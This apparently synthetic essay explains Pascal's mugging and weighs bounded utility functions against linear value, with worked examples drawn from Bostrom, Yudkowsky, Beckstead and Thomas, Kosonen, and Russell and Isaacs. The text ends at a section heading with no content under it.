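# Bounded utility as an answer to tiny probabilities of huge stakes, and what it leaves unsolved when evidence arrives

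## Expected utility and Pascal's mugging

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. For each available act, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. The agent then picks the act with the highest total. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls the principle plausible in many ordinary cases but less plausible for extreme risks of very low probability. An almost impossible outcome can be so valuable that it dominates the sum, and the agent then bases its decision on something that will almost certainly never happen.

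One remedy is to bound utility at a finite maximum, so that a promise of unlimited good no longer justifies unlimited sacrifice. This fix is simple but creates problems, and some of the more awkward ones appear only once the agent gets good evidence that the enormous stakes are real.

### Amounts of good and their utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the decision whether to carry an umbrella as its worked example. The formula is

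EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of an act A. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. A bound squeezes the gaps at the top of the scale, which changes how the agent chooses under uncertainty without changing how it ranks the outcomes.

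The amount of some good thing in an outcome is different from the outcome's utility. Daniel Bernoulli made this point about money in 1738. A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing returns 10,000 ducats on average. It can be sensible for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 for it. The ticket offers both men the same ducats, so the difference has to lie in what those ducats are worth to each of them. Bernoulli explained this by saying that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

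It is much less obvious that the value of saving lives diminishes in this way. A ducat is worth less to a rich man because he has already bought the things he most wanted, but the ten-thousandth person rescued from a flood has as much to lose as the first. Many people therefore find it natural to value saving n lives at n times the value of saving one, whatever else exists. This view, which we can call linear value, seems to be little more than a refusal to treat some people as counting for less, but an agent who holds it is especially vulnerable to the mugging.

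### Learning from evidence

The other tool is Bayes' rule, which governs how probabilities should change when evidence comes in. A hypothesis's probability before the evidence is its prior, its probability afterward is its posterior, and moving from one to the other is updating. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

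Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives a medical example in which one student in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1:4. A test comes up positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. A positive test makes disease more likely than before, but the student is still more likely to be healthy than sick. When a probability is tiny, it nearly equals the odds, so for the cases below one can multiply the prior probability by the likelihood ratio, as long as the answer stays small.

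### The mugging

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an absurdly large number of people. The best-known retelling is a three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which makes the arithmetic explicit.

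*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue set in a dark alley, where a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will come back tomorrow with double its value, or ten times its value. Pascal declines, putting the chance that the man keeps his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably answers that he thinks he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, since he doubts the man has the larger sum.

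The mugger then offers happy life instead of money, claiming that magical powers from the Seventh Dimension let him grant any finite quantity of it. Pascal has already admitted that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he does not believe in risk aversion or in discounting the future. He gives one chance in a quadrillion that the powers exist, and one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) that the mugger has them and will deliver on any promise he makes, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for it. Pascal's expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days, less the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

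If Pascal makes a mistake, it is probably in the last probability he states. When the mugger offers money, Pascal lowers his probability as the promised amount grows. When the mugger offers magic instead, Pascal gives a single probability for any promise, whatever its size, and the mugger then chooses the amount. No probability above zero would protect Pascal at that point, because the mugger could always promise a larger amount.

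Pascal cannot escape by objecting to infinity either. Pascal's wager, the historical argument for believing in God, involves an infinite reward. A familiar reply is that for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinite sums on both sides cancel because they are the same size. But the mugger says his powers are "strictly finite", and finite sums cancel only if they match exactly. Readers of Yudkowsky's post tried the cancelling reply anyway. One asked why paying the man should make the deaths less likely rather than more. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. That seems enough, because with stakes this large, even a very slight difference in probability between "he will do what he says" and "he will do the opposite" leaves a remainder far larger than everything else in the sum.

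### Why a complexity prior does not help

The obvious repair is to do what Pascal did with the livres and assign lower probabilities to larger promises. This helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and the question is whether any principled way of setting priors makes it fall that fast.

The leading formal candidate is a complexity prior, which gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description. Mathematicians define an object's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it (Hutter 2007, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). A string of a million ones is simple because a very short program prints it, while a random string of the same length needs a program about as long as the string itself. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on this measure, which gives an object of complexity C a probability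 of roughly 2^-C, so each extra bit halves the probability. Nobody can compute these complexities exactly, but they give Occam's razor (prefer the simpler explanation) a precise form.

Evidence can overcome the penalty more easily than its size suggests. As Yudkowsky points out in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at a probability of about one in a million, and it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to bring it to even odds. But anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the result rightly believes in a sequence that had a prior probability of about one in a million.

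For most numbers, the penalty lowers the probability about as fast as the number grows. A number of a hundred random digits has no pattern to exploit, so it takes about 332 bits to write down, and the penalty is a factor of 2^-332, or about 10^-100. More generally, Hutter gives an upper limit of about log n + 2 log log n bits on the complexity of a whole number n, so the penalty for naming n is never much more severe than a factor of 1/n. It can be far milder when n has a short description, and the mugger can choose such a number.

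The mugger will choose a number with a short description. A googol is 10^100, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. Nobody could write out a googolplex in digits, but a program of a dozen characters defines it. Yudkowsky compares an offer to save a googol lives with an offer to save a googolplex. To the first, one can reply that the mugger's claim to run our world as a computer simulation is much more complicated than it sounds in English. A full description would have to include the physics of his universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. It might well take more than 332 bits, which is enough to offset a googol. For a googolplex, the same reply would need a description on the order of a googol bits long. That is 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody can seriously claim that the story is that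 complicated.

Suppose the whole scenario takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its prior is then about 10^-301, and the expected number of lives saved is a googolplex times that, or 10^(10^100 − 301). Subtracting 301 from an exponent as large as a googol makes no practical difference. The threat can also involve numbers far larger than a googolplex. The 2007 post used Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which 3^^3 means 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger in the post threatens 3^^^^3 people, a number that adds one more arrow and takes only a few more bits to describe.

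By this standard, Bostrom's mugger offered too little. Yudkowsky is willing to put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10^18, which would be enough to reject an offer of a quintillion happy days. He argues that it takes at least two stacked exponentiations to outweigh a single-exponential penalty. This correction to the example is fair, but the structure of Bostrom's argument still holds, since his mugger could also offer a googolplex of happy days.

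Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses for the computing time and memory they need, which would count against a universe with 3^^^^3 people. He called this a hack and doubted it was true. The same rule would favour the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation. Another proposal, the leverage penalty, lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of people one could affect if it were true, but it has other problems.

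The problem does not really need a mugger, or magic, because the prior already contains every hypothesis on which some small act affects a googolplex people, whether or not a stranger mentions it. That is why Yudkowsky's 2007 worry was about an AI that actually computed such sums, whereas a person would dismiss the mugger. In Dylan Balfour's sequel to the dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. *Pascal's Muggle* criticizes the way people came to apply the term "Pascal's mugging" to any charitable appeal with high stakes, regardless of whether the probability was low. High stakes alone are no objection to an appeal, because the puzzle arises only when the probability is tiny and its product with the stakes is still enormous.

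### Two tests and a standing example

Most people are sure that one should not pay the mugger, and it is easy to build an agent that refuses by assigning his claim a probability of exactly zero. But such an agent could never learn that it was wrong, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates the problem with a scene in which, after the refusal, the mugger's clothes turn into black robes filled with tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky while people in the next street scream. The person still refuses, and explains that no evidence could ever be enough. Although the first refusal seemed sensible, refusing on the same grounds after seeing this evidence looks like an inability to learn.

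So a satisfactory account has to pass two tests. An agent should refuse the *bare offer*, an unsupported promise, however large the payoff. It should also respond sensibly to the *evidenced offer*, the same promise backed by strong evidence of the mugger's powers. People disagree about what "sensibly" requires, but at a minimum the agent should update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then make choices that fit what it has learned. It need not give the mugger everything he asks for.

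To test every proposal on the same numbers, suppose the mugger asks for $5 and promises to save a googolplex lives.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| What $5 is worth if the agent keeps it | 0.001 of a life |
| Probability of the bare offer being genuine | 10^-20 |
| Likelihood ratio of the strong evidence | 10^12 |
| Probability after that evidence | about 10^-8 |
| K, for an agent with bounded utility | 10^10 lives |

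These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The value of $5 assumes that $5,000 spent elsewhere saves a life. The figure of 10^-20 was chosen because it is very small but nowhere near as small as one over a googolplex, and it already accounts for the few bits needed to name the number. The likelihood ratio is somewhat more generous than the "at least a billion to one" that Yudkowsky assigns to the torn sky. It raises the probability of the mugger's story to one in a hundred million, so the agent still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. K, the saturation scale, is the number of lives at which a bounded utility function begins to level off, and it is irrelevant to an agent with linear value.

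That agent pays for the bare offer if the mugger promises enough lives. The chance that a promise of N lives is honest gives the agent an expected gain of N × 10^-20 lives, which exceeds the 0.001 of a life it gives up once N is above 10^17. Bostrom's quintillion happy days, at 80 years to a life, come to about 3 × 10^13 lives, or 3 × 10^-7 of a life in expectation, so the agent would keep its money. The mugger then only has to multiply his promise by a few thousand. If he promises a googolplex of lives, the expected gain is 10^(10^100 − 20) lives, and the agent should give up everything it owns and any number of actual lives on Earth if he asks for them.

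The evidence makes very little difference to this agent, which had already handed over the money. The agent updates correctly, and its expected gain rises by a factor of 10^12, to 10^(10^100 − 8) lives. The mugger could have produced the same rise without the display in the sky by adding twelve zeros to the number of lives he promised.

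## How a bound defeats the bare offer, and what it gives up

An agent with linear value pays because the mugger can always raise his promise. A bound prevents this from working, because a bigger promise adds almost nothing once the promised outcome is close to the most that any outcome can be worth. The agent does not have to revise any probabilities, so the chance that the bare offer is genuine can stay at 10^-20 however many lives the mugger promises.

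### Hard caps and smooth bounds

The crudest bound is a hard cap. The agent values n lives at n until n reaches K, and at K from then on. If K is 10^10, the agent has no reason to save twenty billion people rather than ten billion, all else equal. That seems bad enough to rule out a hard cap for lives.

The standing example uses a smooth bound, v(n) = K(1 − e^(−n/K)). When the agent has already saved n lives, one more is worth e^(−n/K), which keeps shrinking as n grows but never reaches zero. Saving more people is therefore always better. With K at 10^10, the values look like this:

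| Lives saved | What they are worth | What one more life is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999.99995 | 0.9999999 |
| 8 × 10^9 (roughly everyone alive) | 5.5 × 10^9 | 0.45 |
| 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^9 | 0.37 |
| 10^11 | 9.9995 × 10^9 | 0.000045 |
| A googolplex | just under 10^10 | practically nothing |

At the scale of anything a charity or a hospital does, this agent's utility is almost exactly linear in the number of lives saved. It will pay ten times as much to save 20,000 people as to save 2,000. Its utility levels off noticeably only when the number of lives is comparable to the population of the Earth.

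Many other curves would also work. The LessWrong post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests taking the arctangent of total welfare, which also rises forever towards a ceiling. Scaled to have the same initial slope and ceiling as v, the arctangent approaches the ceiling more slowly. At ten times K, it is about 4% below the ceiling, while v is less than 0.005% below it.

The mugger in Yudkowsky's original version threatens to kill people, so an agent needs a lower bound on utility as well as an upper one to resist him. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, includes both bounds in her definition, which requires the utility of every outcome to stay within some fixed distance of zero. The obvious way to extend v is to mirror it, so that no number of deaths counts for more than K deaths.

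*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) separates two justifications for a bound, one about how good things are and the other about how to weigh risks. On the first, value itself levels off, so that a universe with a googolplex of happy people is hardly better than one with a hundred billion. On the second, value grows without limit, but the utility function that guides choices under risk levels off, which amounts to extreme caution when the stakes are huge. The agent makes the same choices either way, so v can stand for both. But anyone who defends the bound has the difficult task of arguing either that extra people add less and less value or that such caution is reasonable.

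### When the agent pays

Suppose that paying the mugger costs the agent c, and that he will then save n lives with probability p. The agent pays if p × v(n) is greater than c. But v(n) is less than K for every n, so p × v(n) is always less than p × K. If p × K is no greater than c, no promise will get the mugger the money. If p × K is greater than c, some finite promise will.

So the agent pays only if p × K exceeds c. Here c is 0.001 of a life and K is 10^10 lives, which puts the threshold at p = 10^-13. The bare offer has a probability of 10^-20, ten million times too small, and the agent refuses it at a googolplex lives or at any other number. (The calculation treats v as starting from zero, as if the agent's own choice were the only source of value in the world. Dropping that assumption causes trouble later.)

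The agent still places some value on the offer. A 10^-20 chance of reaching the ceiling is worth 10^-10 of a life, or half a millionth of a dollar if saving a life costs $5,000. Kosonen points out that a bounded agent therefore never escapes the mugging entirely, because there is always some sum it would pay. She adds that the limit on its losses may fail if the mugger keeps returning with the same offer. How serious that is depends on whether the visits are separate gambles. If the mugger is simply honest or simply a liar, paying him once already gives the agent the chance of a googolplex lives, and a second googolplex would add practically nothing. If every visit is a fresh gamble with its own chance of success, the payments could add up, but at half a millionth of a dollar each, he would need ten million visits to collect $5.

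The size of K matters much more than the shape of the curve:

| K | The agent pays $5 only if p exceeds | The most the bare offer can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 lives | 10^-9 | 10^-14 of a life |
| 10^10 lives | 10^-13 | 10^-10 of a life |
| 10^80 lives | 10^-83 | 10^60 lives |

The mugger can still take everything from an agent whose utility function is bounded with K at 10^80. To get the first $5, he need only promise a little over 10^17 lives, the same number that was enough for an agent with linear value, because v is still almost a straight line at that point. The bound limits how much he can extract, but a limit of 10^60 lives is too high to protect the agent. Kosonen makes the general point that an agent whose bounds are very far out technically avoids recklessness but still makes choices that most people would call fanatical.

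The agent will refuse to pay $5 for the bare offer, however much is promised, only if K is no more than 10^17. K also can't be too low. With K at 10^6, saving a million people is worth 632,000 and saving all eight billion people on Earth is worth only a million, so the agent would rather save a million for certain than take a 60% chance of saving everyone. With K at 10^10, it would give up the certain million for any chance greater than about 1 in 5,500 of saving everyone, which is close to the threshold of 1 in 8,000 under linear value.

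The range from 10^10 to 10^17 is wide only because the example sets the mugger's probability at 10^-20. An agent that put it at 10^-12 would need a K of 10^9 or less, which is smaller than the Earth's present population. So whether a bound is low enough depends on the agent's probabilities, which is awkward if K is supposed to reflect what lives are worth.

### Refusing at any stakes

Some argue that most people's reaction to the mugger already settles the matter, because refusing no matter the stakes is what it means to have a bounded utility function.

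Suppose an agent prefers one outcome to another, such as keeping $5 to losing it. If its utility has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize good enough that the agent would accept the worse outcome in return for that probability of the prize. Paying the mugger is a trade of this kind, so an agent contradicts itself if it says that its utility is unbounded and that, with the probability held fixed, it would refuse him at any stakes.

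If the agent turns down a 10^-20 chance of saving n lives no matter how large n is, then 10^-20 times the utility of n lives never exceeds 0.001. So the utility of n lives never exceeds 10^17, whatever the agent says about its values.

This is right if the probability stays the same as the promise grows and the agent maximises expected utility. But someone who thinks larger promises are proportionally less likely to be honest, or who ignores very small probabilities altogether, can refuse every promise even with linear value, so their refusal doesn't show that their utility is bounded.

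The case against linear value holds even without the mugger. Suppose humanity could either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long, happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Linear value favours the gamble by a factor of ten, since 10% of 10^102 is 10^101. Almost everyone would choose the sure thing and think the gamble crazy. Neither outcome of the gamble is astronomically improbable, so adopting a more sceptical prior or ignoring tiny chances does not help.

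I think this example counts strongly against linear value, but it isn't evidence for a bound in particular. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of people would also pick the sure 10^100, because a hundredfold increase adds only 2% to the logarithm. But the logarithm has no upper limit, and the logarithm of a googolplex is about 10^100, so this agent would still pay the mugger at odds of 10^-20. The gamble also carries a 90% risk of extinction, so someone might reject it because they care especially about humanity surviving, and not because the extra people count for less.

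A smaller example has a similar weakness. Suppose you can live n more ordinary years, or live the coming year and then repeat it n times, with your memory of it wiped each time. Nearly everyone would choose the ordinary years, even if they expected the coming year to be better than average. This suggests that people do not value a life as a plain sum of good moments, but it is very weak evidence about how the lives of different people add up.

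### The devil's trades

An agent that refuses the mugger however high the stakes must also turn down some offers that look excellent. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the clearest example. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent. After an hour and 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years of happy life with a probability of less than 10^-21, and you die that night.

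Every single trade looked like a good one, but the whole series exchanged a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas show that the puzzle is general, and that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*. For any sure good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite prize that is worth giving up the sure good for, at that probability.
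- It is *timid*. There is some prize, and some slight reduction in the chance of getting it, that no increase in the size of the prize can make up for.
- It is *non-transitive*. It says of some prospects that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. It starts with any sure good. If the theory isn't timid, then for every slight cut in probability there is a bigger prize that more than makes up for it, so we can keep cutting until the probability is as small as we like. Each prospect in the chain is better than the one before, so if the theory is transitive, the last is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. No critical probability can block the chain, because a theory is timid if it refuses such a trade at any probability. A theory that isn't timid must therefore accept one small step down to the supposed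 critical value and another past it.

An agent that maximises expected utility always has transitive preferences, so for it the trilemma reduces to whether its utility is bounded. If its utility is unbounded, then for any sure good and any probability p there is a prize worth more than 1/p times as much, and the agent will give up the sure good for a chance p of that prize. If its utility has an upper limit, the agent is timid, because it eventually reaches a point where no prize can compensate for a slight extra risk.

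Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of the paradox for general readers, gives a version in which each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the last. Start with one life saved for certain, and let the agent have K at 10^10:

| Trades made | Lives saved if the ticket works | Probability | Worth to the agent, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10^9 | 0.991 | 9.4 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 | 6.26 × 10^9 |
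| 11 | 10^11 | 0.989 | 9.890 × 10^9 |
| 12 | 10^12 | 0.988 | 9.881 × 10^9 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 10^-21 | below 10^-11 |

The agent takes eleven trades and refuses the twelfth. At that point it has a 98.9% chance of saving a hundred billion people, and the devil is offering a 98.8% chance of saving a trillion. It would also refuse a 98.8% chance of saving a googolplex, because saving a hundred billion already gives it 99.995% of its maximum utility.

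With the arctangent curve, the agent would accept two more trades and refuse the fourteenth. With K at 10^80, it would refuse the eighty-second, when its ticket still had a 92% chance of working. So even the agent that gives in to the mugger never gets close to accepting the devil's final ticket. The devil has to lower the probability in small steps, and every bounded agent stops trading while the odds are still good. The height of the bound matters against the mugger because he offers long odds from the start.

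### Whether the alternatives are better

Francis suggests that timidity, such as refusing the devil's twelfth trade, might be tolerable in a choice about one's own life. It isn't obvious that living ten times as long is always worth a slightly higher risk of dying now. Timidity is much harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives, because the agent gives up the chance to save another nine hundred billion people to avoid losing a tenth of a percent in probability.

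Beckstead and Thomas give a case where a defender of the bound can't reply that a tenth of a percent is a lot when a hundred billion lives depend on it. A raffle gives a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. Someone offers to replace the mechanism with one that saves 10,000 but has a 1% failure rate, and saves 999 when it fails. That seems a clear improvement. The next replacement saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails, and the pattern continues until the thousandth, which saves 10^1003 people, or nobody when it fails. An agent that accepts every replacement has traded a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003, a kind of trade that timid theories sometimes forbid.

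So a timid theory may have to reject one of these steps. The agent with K at 10^10 rejects the tenth. Switching to the new mechanism would give it a 9.9% chance of saving ten trillion people instead of one trillion, and a 0.1% chance of saving 990 people instead of 991. The agent refuses because of the possible loss of one life, although the possible gain is nine trillion lives and is 99 times as likely.

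The bound can give odd results even with a fair coin. Kosonen compares two prospects. In the first, heads creates a very large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In the second, heads creates far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the utility of both numbers of lives is close enough to the ceiling, the second headache outweighs all the extra lives. A floor has a similarly strange effect. If heads creates a huge number of miserable lives and tails provides one lollipop, an agent with a floor may accept far more miserable lives on heads in return for a second lollipop on tails. The agent can't easily give up the floor, since it needs one to resist a mugger who makes threats. Beckstead and Thomas find lower bounds even less believable than upper ones, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

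These are serious drawbacks, but an agent that avoids timidity by being reckless is not obviously better. It pays the mugger, and it also prefers any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any sure finite good. This is because it would give up the sure good for the same chance of some large enough finite prize, and an infinite prize is better than any finite one. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that such an agent would settle for a finite good only if it had definitive proof that the infinite prize was impossible. The bounded agent doesn't have this problem, because an infinite number of lives can be worth no more to it than K.

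A few philosophers, most prominently Larry Temkin, have defended giving up transitivity instead. One could then approve of every trade the devil offers while denying that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they acknowledge that someone could read their results as support for it. Francis asks how the last deal can fail to be better than the first if the deals keep getting better. Giving up transitivity also offers little guidance to someone who has to pick one of the 50,001 tickets, since every ticket except the last has a better one right after it.

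### A prospect that is worse for Alice and better for nobody

The examples so far count lives as a single total. Kosonen finds a different problem by looking at what each person can expect. She objects to combining a bounded utility function with total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being. An agent who combines them adds up everyone's well-being in each possible state of the world, applies the bounded function to that total, and then takes the expectation.

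This procedure can violate ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for every person and better for someone, judged before anyone knows how chance will turn out. This principle is hard to deny, since nobody would have a reason to object to the better prospect.

Kosonen's example involves a woman called Alice and a large number of other people. A fair coin decides how the others fare, and nothing the agent does will affect them. Heads gives them very good lives, and tails gives them neutral lives, which add nothing to the total. The agent chooses only between a safe and a risky prospect for Alice. To see the size of the effect, suppose there are fifty billion other people, count one good life as one unit of well-being, and keep K at 10^10:

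| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else, whatever the agent chooses | 50 billion units | 0 units |
| Alice, if the agent chooses Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, if the agent chooses Risky | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Risky gives Alice 1.2 units on average and Safe gives her 1, so Risky is better for her unless she is extremely cautious. The choice makes no difference to anyone else. But on heads the total is already close to the ceiling, where another unit of well-being is worth only e^-5, or about 0.007, so the half unit Alice gains counts for 0.003. On tails the total is near zero, and the tenth of a unit she loses counts in full, for 0.1. The loss outweighs the gain by a factor of about thirty, so the agent chooses Safe even though it is worse for Alice.

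Kosonen proves that giving Alice a different attitude to risk won't avoid the problem as long as utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to raise or lower Alice's well-being by the same amount, and the agent never ranks it below doing nothing, whatever the total well-being of everybody else. Then each additional step up in the total must be worth at least as much as the step before it, and enough of these steps would take utility past any limit. So an agent with a ceiling must rank the gamble below doing nothing at some total. By the same reasoning in reverse, an agent with a floor must rank it above doing nothing at some other total. But whether the gamble is good for Alice depends on her own life, not on how many strangers are happy. So whether we think the gamble is good or bad for her, there is some world in which the agent ranks the options the opposite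 way.

The result is especially awkward for utilitarians because of a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if what is good for each person and what is good overall both follow expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Many people regard this as one of the best arguments for utilitarianism. But the sum is unbounded if there is no limit to how many people there could be. A utilitarian who adopts a bound therefore has to reject the theorem's conclusion, and with it one of the premises.

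In the example, the coin that decides Alice's fortunes also decides whether fifty billion people have good lives, so the total varies widely. When the total hardly varies between outcomes, the bounded function is almost a straight line across the relevant range and the conflict is tiny. With K at 10^10, the problem is therefore confined to choices in which something like the survival of humanity is also at stake, but people who worry about large numbers tend to care about those choices.

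The ex ante Pareto principle is also disputed. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions we may use. Kosonen says that ignoring small probabilities, the main rival to a bound, also violates ex ante Pareto, so the principle gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. Ranking populations by average well-being would avoid the conflict if each individual's utility is bounded. But averaging has a worse defect, because it can rank adding some people with miserable lives above adding a larger number whose lives are good but below average.

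### Whether values really level off

Someone who defends a bound can accept all these results and reply that they accurately describe what people care about. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post defending bounded utility, describes its author's attempt to imagine better and better utopias. The improvements get smaller and seem to approach an optimum, whether they come from adding happy people or from making one person extremely happy. He thinks that if his utility were unbounded, he could always find another change that improved the world by a similar amount. An agent that only wanted paperclips could do this, since it could always add more of them.

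This is one person's introspection, and he says he does not know how many people would report the same. A commenter on the post wonders whether a similar intuition about a single life just reflects people getting used to good things. I think it's also hard to tell a limit on value from a limit on imagination. Someone who pictures a utopia of 10^12 people and then one of 10^15 will probably picture much the same thing both times, whether or not the second is a thousand times better.

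Another commenter raises a dilemma about where to put the ceiling. If it's at a practical height, it looks like ordinary insensitivity to large numbers. If it's as high as the numbers in the mugger's threats, the agent might as well be unbounded. The author replies that his ceiling is very high, above what he hopes for humanity if things go well, but not wildly above it. The standing example has room for such a ceiling, since any K from 10^10 to 10^17 lives gives reasonable answers to both ordinary rescues and the bare offer. But hopes for humanity can be larger. Russell quotes an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10^23 people. An agent that set K at that number of lives would value the bare offer at up to 1,000 lives and pay the mugger up to $5 million.

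The more basic objection is that how much someone cares about other people doesn't determine what is good for them. I may care less about each additional person as the numbers grow, just as I care less about strangers than about my friends, but that does not make rescue any less good for the people rescued. Kosonen calls it odd that additional happy lives should matter less because there are already many of them, and Beckstead and Thomas note that the most natural understanding of utilitarianism implies linear value. The levelling off may be no defect for an agent that is only trying to satisfy its own preferences, but an agent that is meant to be impartial needs a further reason to accept it.

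Some reasons for bounding utility do not depend on what anyone cares about. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded, so anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept the drawbacks above. An agent with unbounded utility may also have expected utilities with no definite value, or may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

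## How unbounded utility disrupts learning

An agent with unbounded utility can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still respond badly to evidence. It may reverse a choice it has just made after learning a new fact, whatever that fact is. If its prior is broad enough, it can't rank its options, however much evidence it gets. Bounding utility fixes both problems, which is a better argument for the bound than intuitions about Pascal's mugging.

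### A ticket that beats every prize

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St. Petersburg game in 1713. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. Suppose the prize is instead 2^n lives saved, and the player values every life saved equally. There is a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so a ticket to play is worth more than any finite number of lives, even though every possible prize is finite.

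The player would therefore trade any winnings for a new ticket, and can work this out before the first flip. If the coin takes 40 flips, the player has saved more than a trillion people, and would give them all up for another try.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows how this oddity can lose someone money. Lin values every dollar as much as the last, and she owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers to swap it for another ticket, B, which runs on a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip to the stranger's house costs $50, so the swap would leave Lin with an equally good ticket and $50 more, and she sets out. When she arrives, but before she swaps, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she won't trade it for B's $16 plus the $100, and she goes home with A, $50 poorer.

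She would also have gone home after any other result for B. She could have foreseen this, and staying at home would have left her $50 better off however the coins landed.

Planning ahead doesn't help Lin. In a second version, the stranger will tell her what A has paid and then offer to swap it for B if she pays $100. Lin knows that she will accept whatever the result is. Before hearing it, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to stop the stranger from coming. She pays to avoid the information even though she could have listened and kept A for free.

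Ordinary maximisers of expected utility never do this. I. J. Good's 1966 theorem shows that, under suitably ideal conditions, free information never has negative value for them. Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to her violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, then it is at least as good overall, even when the question has infinitely many possible answers. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and she prefers A given any result for B, so no overall ranking of the two tickets could agree with both sets of preferences.

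The bounded agent in the standing example, with K at 10^10, avoids this problem and finds some results good news and others bad, as it should. It values the ticket at about 33 lives, because prizes far above K add almost nothing. If it wins 32 lives or fewer, it would rather have another ticket, and if it wins 64 or more, which happens one time in 32, it would rather keep its winnings.

One could defend Lin by saying that each of her decisions was reasonable when she made it, and that rationality doesn't govern how a person's choices at different times fit together. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence would equally excuse people who violate the finite version of the principle, and that version is a central part of the case for maximising expected utility.

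### Menger's demand for a bound

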